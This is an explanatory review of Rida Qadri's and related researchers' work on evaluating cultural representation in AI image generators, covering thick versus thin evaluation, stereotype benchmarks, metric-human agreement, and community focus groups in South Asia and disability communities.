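# Rida Qadri's proposals for community-centred evaluation of cultural representation in AI

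## Why Qadri objects to universal tests of cultural representation

Rida Qadri is a researcher at Google Research who studies how generative AI affects cultures outside the West. She holds a doctorate in computational urban science from MIT. According to Stanford PACS's profile *Rida Qadri*, her earlier work was about mobility apps that fail workers in non-western settings. Many of the papers on her Google Research page, *Rida Qadri*, are about whether AI systems depict cultures well and who is in a position to judge.

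Qadri and her co-authors hold that a universal test, which applies the same categories and scoring to every country, cannot establish on its own what a good depiction is. They want the people depicted to help decide.

### How developers test image generators

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on enormous numbers of captioned images from the web, usually with little curation. The prompt "an Indian person" doesn't specify clothes, age, street or weather, so the model fills in those details using associations from its training material.

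Researchers commonly judge the results with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks (here, prompts) with a fixed scoring rule, so that anyone can use it to compare models. The scores can come from annotators, people paid to label or rate outputs, usually in categories that someone else has set. They can also come from an automated metric, which software computes without a person judging each picture. CLIPScore, a widely used metric, converts the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A developer can rerun such a metric after every change to a model.

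In Qadri's papers, cultural representation covers both how a group's people, places, objects and customs appear in an image and what the image suggests about them. Most of the disagreement is about what an image suggests.

### From a construct to a score

Social scientists distinguish a construct, the abstract thing a test is supposed to measure, from its operationalisation, the concrete procedure or score that stands in for it. An IQ test, for example, operationalises intelligence. If the construct is vague, nobody can check whether the score is a good substitute. Raji, Bender and colleagues made this complaint about AI in general in 2021, arguing that a few influential benchmarks were being treated as measures of progress towards general ability, although nobody had shown that they measured it.

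In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) found that researchers seldom define representation before scoring it. Some treat it as lack of bias, some as geographical and cultural similarity, and some as balance. Researchers who use the same word can therefore have different goals, and their results are not comparable. For example, if a developer adjusted a model so that every prompt about Sri Lanka returned an even spread of skin tones, the model would score higher on a measure of balance but might well score lower on a measure of similarity to Sri Lanka.

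Defining the construct is hard because viewers have to interpret images. Qadri and her co-authors rely on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who distinguished three accounts of meaning in *The Work of Representation* (2013). On the reflective account, language and images mirror a meaning that already exists in the world. On the intentional account, they mean whatever their maker wanted to say. On the constructionist account, to which Hall gave most of the chapter, people make meaning through shared systems of signs. One of his examples is the Christian cross, which is physically two planks nailed together and stands for the crucifixion only to people who know the belief. Hall argued that even a lifelike picture of a sheep is a sign that a viewer has to interpret.

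An evaluator who compares a generated picture with a stored correct answer is relying on the reflective account, knowingly or not. This is a reasonable way to judge the planks, but it leaves out what they mean.

Hall's theory does not by itself rule out quantitative evaluation, though. He also held that members of a culture can communicate because they share broadly the same conceptual maps. If so, a researcher could ask fifty Sri Lankans what a picture conveys and count the replies. Qadri's stronger argument concerns who writes the questions. She and her co-authors point out that annotators must fit their judgments into the feedback categories that researchers supply, and that researchers tend to misclassify or discard feedback that doesn't fit. Some researchers, for instance, assess the diversity of generated people with software that classifies skin tone and gender presentation. An annotator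 in a country where skin tone marks no important social boundary can answer a question about skin tone accurately and still tell the researcher very little about representation there.

### Winks, twitches and pictures

The terms "thin" and "thick" description come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made them famous in "Thick Description", the opening essay of *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Geertz retells Ryle's example of two boys rapidly contracting the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. The movements are identical, and Geertz called the difference between a twitch and a wink "unphotographable". A thin description records only the eyelid movement, while a thick description includes who winked, at whom, and what he meant by it, which might be conspiracy, flirtation, parody or practice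 for a later wink.

Qadri and colleagues apply the distinction to testing. Thin evaluation assesses observable features. For example, the Lotus Tower, the tallest structure in Sri Lanka, has a particular form that a generated picture either reproduces or does not. Thick evaluation also considers what a depiction means to the people depicted, in their own context and through discussion with one another. From workshops in South Asia, they drew five criteria ranging from incorrectness to connotation, and found that judgments became more subjective and more dependent on shared cultural knowledge towards the connotation end.

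Qadri and her colleagues object that developers use thin measures for thick constructs, then treat the resulting number as if it covered both the thin and thick parts. The objection depends on whether the thick part matters to people, an empirical question that their own workshops and an earlier study of South Asia in 2023 were meant to answer.

### Datasets as maps

In October 2025, Qadri, Michael Madaio and Mary Gray extended the argument to the data used to build both models and tests, in *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, an opinion essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. A developer who learns that a model handles a culture badly will usually turn to a dataset of values, offensive terms or cultural artefacts. They compare such a dataset to a map, which is useful to people who know how it distorts, as the Mercator projection distorts the relative sizes of continents,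 but dangerous to people who mistake it for the land.

Skin tone is the essay's main example of a category that is not meaningful everywhere. Developers often use it as a proxy for race or ethnicity, but in many places it is not a relevant social marker. The essay cites the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, who had no need to think of herself as Black in Nigeria, where she was Igbo and Roman Catholic, and acquired the label only after moving to the United States. A dataset that sorts the world's faces by skin tone would apply one society's way of classifying people to everyone else.

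Moderation systems show the same fault with the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr". Social media platforms have censored it as harmful, but speakers use it for many kinds of death, including death from illness. Whether the word is dangerous depends on who says it, to whom and about what, and a list of forbidden terms doesn't record any of that. Classifiers trained on such lists have also flagged words that communities had reclaimed, such as "queer".

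Qadri and her co-authors argue that more data would not solve this problem, because every collection reflects a particular viewpoint and time. The photographs of a non-western city that are easiest to scrape may come from tourists or museum collections, and their labels may reflect the same perspectives. Customs and the meanings of words also change, so a cultural dataset starts to become outdated as soon as it is labelled.

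Qadri and her colleagues propose four remedies. First, where a concept is contested, annotators or subject experts should meet in workshops and debate the labels, instead of voting separately and having software average the votes. Second, annotators should have relevant expertise. This means at least lived experience of the setting, which the researchers distinguish from citizenship, and it can include training in museum curation, archives or heritage preservation. Third, a dataset could store several interpretations of one object. An Akan drum, for example, may be an object of trauma in the history of the slave trade and an ordinary part of social life in Akan culture today. A system trained on such records might answer a question about saris by offering the user several kinds to explore. Fourth, developers should document provenance, including who took the photographs, who labelled them,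 how they chose the objects and which uses the collection does not suit. The researchers cite the Dollar Street collection of household items, which gives country and monthly income, as a start that does not go far enough.

The essay proposes a programme but reports no experiment showing that a model trained or tested this way does better. Its strongest claim, that a single correct label "will always work against cultural diversity", applies only to socially complex data, and would be false of a label naming the Lotus Tower. The remedies also differ greatly in the effort they require. Any team can record who took its photographs, but holding workshops on every contested concept in every country would be a very large undertaking.

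### Counting stereotypes in 135 groups

Qadri has also worked on the kind of large-scale measurement that her later papers criticise. She co-authored *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024), a study of how often generated pictures of people repeat known national stereotypes. It covered 135 nationalities, whereas earlier studies had either examined a few groups closely or concentrated on the United States and the West.

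The team began with SeeGULL, an existing dataset that pairs nationalities with stereotypical attributes in text, such as "Mexicans, sombrero" or "Germans, practical". Three annotators rated whether a picture could show each of its 1,994 attributes. The researchers kept the 385 that all three agreed a picture could show, including "sombrero" and "poor", and dropped the rest, including "kind" and "talkative".

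They then used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model from 2022, to generate 15 pictures for each nationality from three neutral prompts such as "a photo of [nationality] person". Annotators saw each picture with attributes in batches of five, but weren't told the nationality. Half of the attributes were stereotypes of that group, and half were drawn at random from the rest of the list. Annotators ticked the attributes they thought were visible and drew boxes around the evidence. Three people judged each of the 40,057 pairings of picture and attribute. The annotators identified with different nationalities, but all lived in the United States.

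The arithmetic is simple. If annotators saw an attribute n times across a group's pictures and ticked it k times, its likelihood is k/n. Averaging over a group's stereotypes gives one likelihood, averaging over an equal number of random attributes gives another, and the group's "stereotypical tendency" is the ratio:

θ = L(stereotypical) / L(random)

θ averaged about three, but it was 27 for Nigerians. For a few groups, including Togolese and Swedes, annotators ticked no random attributes, so the ratio has no finite value. With only 15 pictures per group, the individual figures are fragile. "Poor" had a likelihood of 0.5 for Bangladeshis. When the attributes were weighted by SeeGULL's ratings of how offensive they are, depictions of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia scored comparatively worse.

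A further experiment tested how easily a prompt could steer the model away from its stereotype. The researchers generated three sets of pictures for each nationality, using default prompts, prompts that named a stereotype, and prompts that named some other attribute. They then compared the sets by the similarity of their numerical encodings. For 121 of the 135 groups, the default pictures were closer to the stereotyped set than to the set with other attributes. Pictures of "a Bangladeshi person", "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much alike, whereas the Swiss equivalents differed clearly.

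That finding is substantial, and no workshop could have produced it. But it covers only the overlap between the pictures and a list of associations that researchers had already collected. The list is uneven, with 63 visual attributes for Australians and just one each for about 30 nationalities. A damaging depiction missing from the list would not affect θ. The annotators' task also requires more interpretation than it appears to. To tick "poor" or "elegant", somebody living in the United States has to apply an idea of what poverty or elegance looks like, and a Bangladeshi viewer might dispute that idea when it is applied to a picture of a Dhaka street.

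In a 2025 review of the field, Qadri and colleagues listed ViSAGe, one of Qadri's own papers, among the studies that leave the construct of representation unexamined or implicit. Jha and colleagues had already conceded part of this criticism in ViSAGe. They did not claim that every stereotypical attribute is undesirable, they warned against using the dataset to certify a model as free of stereotypes, and they recommended that future versions involve communities with lived experience of the harms.

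### How closely software tracks people's expectations

If automated metrics agreed well with people from the cultures concerned, Qadri's objection would matter much less in practice. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), a mostly Montreal-based team, provide the best figures on this agreement in *CulturalFrames*. They describe the thick-evaluations paper as a concurrent study and say they share its emphasis on depth.

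The team chose ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. They took statements about family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates from Cultural Atlas, an educational resource built on community interviews, and used the language model GPT-4o to turn them into short everyday scenes. Software and local annotators screened these prompts, leaving 983, from which four image models produced 3,637 pictures. Three annotators rated each picture, giving 10,911 ratings. Nearly all the annotators were born and raised in the relevant country, held its nationality and still lived there, though the team relaxed the residence rule for China.

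The design separates explicit expectations from implicit ones. In the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the couple is explicit. The sacred fire and the priest are implicit, because the prompt doesn't mention them but a viewer who knows such weddings looks for them. Annotators scored how well the picture matched the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. If the score was below 1, they also said which kind of element was wrong.

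Annotators gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Of those cases, 68% involved an explicit element (about 30% of all ratings) and 49% an implicit one (about 22%), with some involving both. The explicit errors are some evidence against the view that models have mastered literal content and fail only on deeper meaning. But the words annotators most often marked as badly depicted included "Iranian", "Brazilian" and "Japanese", so many of the "explicit" errors were also cultural. Annotators in Japan and Iran mostly complained of missing implicit elements, while about two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit ones.

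The team then compared the human ratings with automated metrics using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the pictures in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For how well a picture matched its prompt, the best metric, UnifiedReward, reached 0.31, and VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o as its judge, reached 0.30. CLIPScore did consistently poorly. VIEScore also gives written reasons for its scores, but these overlapped little with the annotators' reasons. Four language models rated the overlap 2.19 out of 5 on average.

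The correlation of 0.31 does not settle the matter in Qadri's favour, because the correlation between one human rater and another was only 0.38. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.32. The best software therefore predicted a person's rating almost as well as a compatriot's rating did, and both predicted it badly. Disagreement about these pictures is apparently normal, even within one country, which fits the view that representation is a matter of interpretation. It also means that replacing the software with three local annotators and averaging their scores would not produce a firm answer. This is presumably why Qadri and her co-authors want people to discuss pictures as well as rate them.

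Part of the shortfall is an ordinary engineering problem. When Nayak and colleagues gave VIEScore the guidelines they had written for human raters, its correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.32. UnifiedReward, which was trained on human preferences with no special attention to culture, scored 0.31, compared with 0.17 for its base model. The image models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the 44% is weak evidence about the generators people use now. Newer models are less likely to reduce the disagreement between raters.

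### The case for standard scores

Comparing models requires testing them in the same way. CulturalFrames gave every model the same prompts and rated the images on the same scale. GPT-Image averaged 0.85 for how well its images matched the prompt, Imagen 3 averaged 0.79, and the two open models averaged 0.66 and 0.63. Someone choosing a model for a school publisher in Chile can use these scores. A transcript of a discussion in Lahore, however perceptive, would not rank the four models. The 2025 workshops also reached only 37 people in three countries, and covering 135 nationalities at that pace would take years.

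In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that data-based methods are powerful because they use standard categories that people can apply repeatedly at great scale, but that this standardisation also limits what they can collect. Qadri and colleagues accept both points. They call for an ecosystem of thick and thin evaluation, citing the anthropologist John Jackson's view that social inquiry must start with thin description but also needs more. They think a thin test is probably better for assessing a landmark's shape, but note that nobody has yet validated their proposed division of labour between thick and thin evaluation.

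In March 2026 Qadri co-authored a plan for large-scale measurement, *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026). It defines cultural intelligence before choosing indicators for it, which answers the complaint about undefined terms. Some indicators are knowledge-based, such as whether a model names the right ingredients of a regional dish. Others are perception-based, such as whether people find a reply appropriate, and these usually need human raters or software trained on human ratings. The paper calls the combination a "thick evaluation". It uses the phrase more loosely than the 2025 paper did, since a language model imitating raters doesn't take part in a discussion.

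Dev and colleagues add an argument for explicit standards that the thick-evaluations paper does not make. Communities dispute their own norms, and a test that rewards whatever most raters find fitting may entrench an oppressive custom. If the test states its norms openly, a developer can see the custom and decide to override it. Purely perception-based evaluation does not allow this. But somebody has to supply the norms and facts, and reference databases and language models can supply only what someone has already digitised. Dev and colleagues see no substitute for going directly to communities to learn about local customs, rituals and dialects that never reached the web.

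## Finding failures with the people depicted

Three years before that plan, in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) asked 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well to suggest prompts for image generators and then discuss the pictures. They wanted to learn what kinds of failure exist, which has to be known before anyone can measure how often each one occurs. They left that measurement to later work.

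### How the focus groups worked

The researchers advertised through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions in the three countries and their own professional contacts. They looked for people who knew one of the countries from living there, working in its cultural institutions or studying it, and did not require citizenship or current residence. They received 219 responses and excluded spam, people who had only visited as tourists and people who worked for a major technology firm. They invited 52 people, of whom 36 took part: 15 for Pakistan, 13 for India and 8 for Bangladesh. Each participant received the local equivalent of about $300.

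The people recruited this way could explain what was wrong with a picture. Seventeen were academic researchers, and nine worked in museums, the arts and similar fields. The other ten had lived experience but not necessarily professional training in culture. However, everyone had to speak English, and the researchers concede that the group probably leaned towards the urban upper classes. Participants might therefore object to different things in a picture of Peshawar than a rickshaw driver there would.

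Each participant attended two 90-minute online sessions with people from the same country, usually in groups of seven to nine. In the first session, they discussed good and bad portrayals they had come across in the media and looked at sample AI images of Western and South Asian subjects. They then completed a survey in which they suggested five prompts, explained why each mattered, and listed festivals, landmarks, artists, historical figures or stories worth testing. In the second session, three weeks later, they looked at pictures.

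In a group, one person's remark can remind another of something, which doesn't happen when annotators work alone. But a confident speaker can also steer the others, and the researchers tried to limit this with small breakout rooms and an anonymous whiteboard. They had less protection against priming. People who have spent an hour and a half recalling bad portrayals of their country are presumably quicker to see them in the next picture. The researchers asked what the images "got right" as well as what they did poorly, which helps a little.

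Between the sessions, the researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts. They reworded some to avoid errors unrelated to culture. For example, "A day in Lahore" might produce pictures of daylight, so they used "People spending their day in Lahore". They also merged some suggestions, such as a garment and a painter's style. This made better use of the participants' time, but it makes the failures harder to diagnose, because either half of a merged prompt may have caused them.

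The team used four models: DALL-E, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion. They randomly assigned each prompt to two of them and kept the first two images from each, so nobody could pick out the worst. Each participant reviewed four or five prompts, few enough to discuss properly. But four images per prompt are far too few to show how often a model fails, and Qadri and colleagues state that they were not systematically evaluating the models.

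### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes the models got the subject itself wrong. "Heer Ranjha" is a famous love story set in rural Punjab. DALL-E produced a lone man whom a Pakistani participant described as a stereotypical North Indian monarch. Heer, the woman, was missing, and Ranjha comes from a farming family. Participants thought a single correct picture of a subject like "a South Asian family" was impossible, but they asked for accuracy where a subject has an accepted form, such as a landmark or a painter's style. The models imitated Monet and Picasso recognisably but could not imitate the Pakistani painter Sadequain. An ordinary benchmark could catch most errors of this kind, provided it included subjects such as Sadequain.

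The second failure was in the defaults, the culture a model depicts when a prompt doesn't specify one. Participants found that these defaults formed a hierarchy. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. "South Asian family" produced clothes that Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants called Indian-looking, and prompts about India mostly produced upper-caste, North Indian subjects. Sometimes the default overrode the prompt, as when pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text, although the day commemorates the campaign for Bengali.

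Participants also objected to tropes, the stock images that stand in for a place or group. One Pakistani participant got a dusty street with a few rickshaws for the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", and missed the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. In pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore the traditional shalwar kameez and most wore prayer caps. Another participant pointed out that Pakistani men often wear Western clothes.

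Participants complained that these images are repeated, though none of them is exactly false, since Peshawar does have dusty streets. The paper's title borrows Stuart Hall's phrase "regime of representation", which means a dominant pattern of images across the media that shapes how others see a marginalised group. An Indian participant compared the generated images to "tourist's photos". Several people described the consequences in their own lives, such as foreigners asking whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*.

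It is hard to establish repetition from four pictures, though. Participants had already seen a lifetime of similar images in films and news reports. Their reactions are good evidence of how such a picture strikes someone who has to live with the stereotype, but they don't reliably show how often the models produced it. ViSAGe supplied some evidence on frequency a year later.

### What newer generators do

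The four models dated from 2022, so their pictures are now of historical interest. Image generators have since become much better at following instructions. On the test in *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), which covers composition and reasoning but not culture, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 54.8 and its later Nano Banana Pro scored 85.0. Newer models probably recognise more subjects as a result, but Stable Diffusion 3 still missed some. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that when asked for a Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, it produced South Asian homes, people and food.

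Tropes have lasted longer. For *Back to the Communities* (2025), Kiden, Peter and colleagues asked people from eight countries to judge 312 pictures made with Google's Gemini app. The judges saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures, and found about half of those demeaning. Pakistani judges saw the shalwar kameez shown as a theatrical costume, and saw no contemporary architecture. Ugandans got rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital.

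Part of the cause may now lie outside the image model, because many systems rewrite a user's prompt to add detail before generating an image. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) separates the two stages in tests of DALL-E 3, GPT-Image and Imagen. For India, the image models added bindis, dhotis and curry even when given the original prompts, and the rewriting step added marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. Retraining only the image model would therefore leave some of the stereotypes in place. None of these studies reran the 2023 prompts, so we can't tell from them how much has changed for Heer Ranjha or Peshawar.

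### Who gets to judge

The failures participants noticed in 2023 depended on who they were. One Indian participant was an academic and a Dalit, a member of the group the caste system places lowest. In the pictures for "Daily life of a Dalit person", she saw dirt, hardship and poverty, with none of the songs, dances or celebrations she would have included. For "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house", the model drew an upper-caste Diwali. Only participants from an oppressed caste described such tropes in depth. Similarly, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained far more than Indians that "South Asian" pictures looked Indian.

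Qadri and colleagues did not recruit systematically by caste, so with a slightly different group of 13 Indians, their paper might have had nothing on Dalits. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) have since published an audit focused on caste, *Beyond Categories of Caste*.

Kiden and colleagues found the same problem in Switzerland. Gemini drew someone in Bavarian lederhosen when asked for a Swiss person. Two French-speaking Swiss judges gave the picture 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German-speaking judge gave it 1. Averaging the scores would have obscured the best-informed judgment. The groups that agreed most, the Irish and the Pakistanis, consisted of women of similar ages. High agreement among judges may therefore mean only that the researchers recruited similar people.

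Qadri and colleagues doubt that communities can ever be divided finely enough, even by narrowing from South Asians to Indians to Dalits. Every boundary leaves someone out, and a narrower group still has its own inequalities, which its label can hide. They recommend that researchers stay alert to whose voices a definition favours. This is sensible, but it does not give evaluators a rule for deciding when a panel is good enough, which they need when choosing whom to invite.

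*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft-led team's work with three advocacy organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, that represent people with visual impairments or people with dwarfism. An organisation has a membership list and established ways of consulting its members, so the researchers didn't have to decide who belonged. Membership didn't always depend on having the disability, since the American group includes many relatives of average height. The arrangement also leaves the organisation's leaders to decide who speaks for whom, and Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of power between leaders and members may vary.

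### Why the study was not participatory

Qadri and her co-authors call the 2023 study "community-centered rather than participatory". Researchers in a community-centred evaluation treat members of the depicted group as experts but may still make all the decisions, whereas in a participatory one they share decisions with community members. Participants in this study suggested prompts and interpreted pictures, but the researchers generated the images beforehand, for time and safety reasons, and so controlled what everyone saw. The four researchers also analysed the transcripts themselves. They describe this as a limited form of engagement and hope to design the research agenda and analyse the results with communities in future.

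The findings can support only limited conclusions because participants could identify failures in the pictures they were shown but couldn't reword the prompt on the spot to see whether a failure went away. They also couldn't change the subject of the study from image quality to, say, who profits from the pictures.

Some participants doubted that better images were the right goal. The models had failed to produce a print in the style of kalamkari, a traditional Indian textile art, which an evaluator would normally record as a defect. One Indian participant saw a danger in fixing it, because easy mass production can "run roughshod over people's practices". A Pakistani participant wondered whether it would be better to opt out altogether, since the volume of existing media meant that AI would never be representative. An evaluation designed only to improve the images would not record these views.

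### The charge of extraction

Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, developed this worry into a general objection. They argue that companies and academics commonly invite marginalised people to improve AI systems by promising that their communities will benefit, without explaining how. Some of this work also exposes participants to demeaning pictures of themselves.

They make their argument through an invented case. Thuy, a cultural preservation activist in Vietnam, labels photographs of Vietnamese artefacts for a technology company and receives a single payment. The company puts its improved image generator behind a paywall, so Thuy's neighbours must pay for a product that their own community's knowledge made better. Textbook publishers, who can now generate accurate Vietnamese scenes, stop hiring Vietnamese advisers. Other users find it easier to make convincing impersonations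 or violent images. Better representation in the media might still change attitudes, but Dalal and colleagues cite research suggesting that visibility alone does little for a group's material circumstances.

The 2023 study looks fairly similar. It also involved a large company's researchers, a one-time payment, and a set of prompts that could help the company improve its products. The objection concerns whether the exchange was fair, and it does not make the findings less accurate. The paywall matters less where a generator has a free version, but the concern about textbook publishers does not depend on price, and it becomes more serious as the pictures improve.

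Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that Thuy's case is speculative, and they do not want participation to stop. They suggest giving contributors authorship, letting communities own the datasets, writing licences that restrict use, and paying royalties. The Māori nonprofit Te Hiku Media, for instance, built its own speech transcription models and shares data only with organisations that accept its conditions. Dalal and colleagues also want researchers to leave room for refusal. They cite scholars who noticed that voice-cloning software performed poorly on gay speakers and chose not to improve it, because a better version could help people mock or surveil them.

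Thieme and colleagues adopted several of these remedies. Each disability organisation signed a contract and received money for its time, and its project lead worked three days a week for three months. The leads first defined good representation for their communities, then assembled libraries of 400 pictures to illustrate it. The researchers removed clearly offensive AI images before asking for ratings, and people from all three organisations are among the paper's authors. These steps largely address fair pay and credit, but they do less to give the organisations control over their data, because the contracts also required them to release their datasets openly, which lets companies use the data without paying for it.

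### From focus groups to larger tests

*Towards Globally Responsible and Human-Centered Text-to-Image Evaluations* (Qadri, Shelby and Denton, 2023), a short workshop paper drawn from the same study, proposes three tiers of evaluation. Automated tools can handle large volumes of images but detect only what software can recognise. Crowdsourced raters, choosing from fixed options, can identify clothes or festivals that software misses. Direct engagement with communities is the slowest tier, and researchers use it to learn what the software and the raters should look for. Qadri and her colleagues did not expect developers to hold focus groups after every change to a model.

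Qadri and her co-authors named three things that communities can supply. The first is knowledge of how models fail and whom the failures harm, as in the cases above. The second is a broader idea of diversity. Developers in the United States tend to check skin tone and gender, but the South Asian participants also paid close attention to class, caste, region and nationality, and to whether a picture made their country look modern or fifty years out of date. A count based on nationality, like the one in ViSAGe, would miss caste. The third is the visual evidence participants relied on, including clothing, the script on signs, the look of a city and how expensive a house seemed. Researchers could turn some of this into questions for raters.

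The last is a richer set of prompts, and the researchers built a database of more than 500 from the participants' suggestions. Earlier tests had mostly compared a neutral prompt, such as "A doctor", with one that names a group. The new prompts become more specific in steps, from "A person in a marketplace" to a South Asian person, a Bangladeshi person and then a Bangladeshi woman. A tester generates pictures at each level and looks for the level at which a dominant culture takes over. If "a South Asian person" always looks Indian, the model is treating Indian as the default for the region, which a test using only the first prompt would miss.

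The workshop paper does not test the database on a model or show that the wider categories improve a benchmark. It also leaves open the hardest part of the translation, which is how to rate images on questions that need discussion. Raters can agree on whether a sign is in Bengali, but the focus groups had to talk through questions like whether a woman's clothes make Bangladesh look backward.

### Disability, and a second study of India

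The same approach has worked for groups not defined by nationality. Qadri co-authored a study of disability, *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 people with disabilities discussed generated images in eight focus groups. They repeatedly saw reductive portrayals. According to Thieme and colleagues' summary, the people in the images looked sad, lonely, inactive or incapable, and the assistive devices were often more prominent than the people using them. Participants suggested that generators should show several different images for each prompt and display the prompt alongside each image. They also disagreed with one another, and the researchers discuss the resulting trade-offs.

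*Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI* (2025) criticises community-centred evaluations for often leaving researchers in charge, so its 21 participants wrote and edited their own prompts, much as ordinary users do. Rewording the prompts did little to improve the pictures, which matters because developers often suggest that dissatisfied users ask again more precisely.

The best independent check on the 2023 findings is *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures* (2024), by Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues at the University of Washington and Pennsylvania State University. They held five focus groups with 25 Indians in late 2023, and each group included people from different regions. Unlike Qadri's team, they generated the pictures live, using Stable Diffusion 2.1, and participants could request follow-up prompts.

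Those follow-up prompts gave the strongest results. When participants saw that the women in a "middle-class Indian family" all wore sarees, they tried "Indian people in Western attire" and then "Indian women in Suits", but the women still wore sarees. The pictures for "Indian woman from South Bombay", one of the country's richest districts, looked much like the poor, rural ones for "Indian woman". Ghosh and colleagues call this exoticism, the exaggeration of certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. They also describe cultural misappropriation, in which a model puts details from one culture or region into another. For example, breakfasts from different parts of India appeared on one plate, and dancers in poses from Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, wore the wrong headgear.

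Participants again found that the model treated North Indian Hindu customs as the Indian norm. Ghosh and colleagues modelled their focus groups on the 2023 study and recruited partly through their own social networks, so the two studies share some weaknesses. But they were different researchers, working with different participants and a newer version of one of the models, and they heard much the same complaints.

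## Working out the criteria with communities

To turn a complaint about a picture into a criterion, an evaluator has to decide what is wrong with the picture and what a better one would show. For example, a participant in the 2023 focus groups pointed out that Pakistani men often wear Western clothes, which could mean the picture was inaccurate, one-sided or insulting. In the 2025 research that introduced thick evaluation, Qadri and colleagues held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to study how people make such decisions.

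### How the workshops worked

The researchers recruited participants through local partners, who were university researchers in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and a research manager in India. They relied on the partners to tell them which social divisions matter in each country, since these differ even between neighbours. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Sri Lanka and Pakistan but not in India. The researchers selected 15 people from each country, and 11 Sri Lankans, 11 Pakistanis and all 15 Indians took part.

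Each participant first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local landmark or event, for example Punjabi women outside Lahore's Wazir Khan Mosque. One of the researchers generated the pictures and gave each person a personal collection to comment on alone, in writing. This gave the researchers a record of what people thought before anyone else could influence them. The participants then met in four-hour workshops, where they discussed pictures and tried to generate some themselves. The Pakistani and Sri Lankan workshops took place in person, and the Indian participants met online in two groups.

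The researchers asked participants whether each picture was a good representation of their cultural experience, and deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. If they had defined "good" as accurate, participants would have looked for errors, and the results would have reflected the researchers' own idea of good representation. Because the terms were undefined, two people may have answered different questions, so their answers can't be added up. That would be a serious flaw in a benchmark, but the researchers wanted to learn how people would interpret the question.

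All four researchers then sorted the transcripts and comments into themes, so they created the categories for the participants' judgments. Although the paper refers to "co-constructing" metrics with communities, the study, like the one in 2023, was community-centred rather than participatory.

### The five criteria

The first criterion, incorrectness, applies to images of a specific physical object. For example, Sri Lankan participants could not generate a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, and anyone with a photograph of the tower could confirm the errors.

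Missingness is the absence of things people expect to see. One Sri Lankan noticed that picture after picture had no post offices, railway stations, local food or beaches, although "we are an island". Another missed the country's distinctive trees.

Specificity concerns whether a detail belongs to the group in question or to a neighbouring or larger one. A woman from Assam, in India's north-east, identified the saris in some pictures as Marathi and thought they suggested a more "mainstream" India. A Pakistani woman found the long dresses and hijabs in another picture more Arab than Pakistani.

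Coherence means that the parts of a picture belong together. In some pictures, people's behaviour didn't suit the place. A Pakistani participant said that women go to the Press Club to protest, but the women in the picture wore jewellery and looked "like they are here for a picnic". An Indian participant objected to people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. She also noticed that pictures of Punjab showed women with covered heads. Her mother and grandmother had covered theirs, but she no longer saw this even in villages.

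Connotation is what a picture implies beyond what it shows. A young Pakistani man complained that everyone in the pictures had a beard, and pointed to a man in the workshop without one. No single beard was inaccurate, but participants thought the beards evoked a Western stereotype of Pakistanis.

Missingness and connotation are hard to judge from one picture. A picture of Sri Lanka doesn't have to include a beach, and one bearded man isn't a stereotype. The participants were objecting to what recurred across many pictures, so an evaluator who asks people to rate pictures one at a time will miss some of their strongest complaints. Software or annotators could count how many of a hundred generated Pakistani men have beards, and people in a workshop could explain why they object to the pattern.

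### What a score of two leaves out

In the Sri Lankan workshop, participants discussed a picture meant to show the Sinhala new year. One man said that the clothes were Tamil, the lanterns looked Chinese and nothing in it symbolised the festival. Another "kind of gave it a two out of five". He thought some of the children were dressed as Sri Lankan children normally are, but he noticed a bindi, a mother who looked European and what might have been a sari on a boy.

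Qadri and colleagues discuss these remarks under coherence, but the remarks also involve other criteria. The absence of any symbol of the new year is missingness, and the Tamil clothes are a failure of specificity. The score of 2 doesn't show any of this, nor what the picture got right or how unsure the man was about the sari. A developer who wanted to raise the score wouldn't know whether to add a festival symbol, change the lanterns or redraw the mother. Another picture might get a 2 for a single insulting detail and need a completely different correction.

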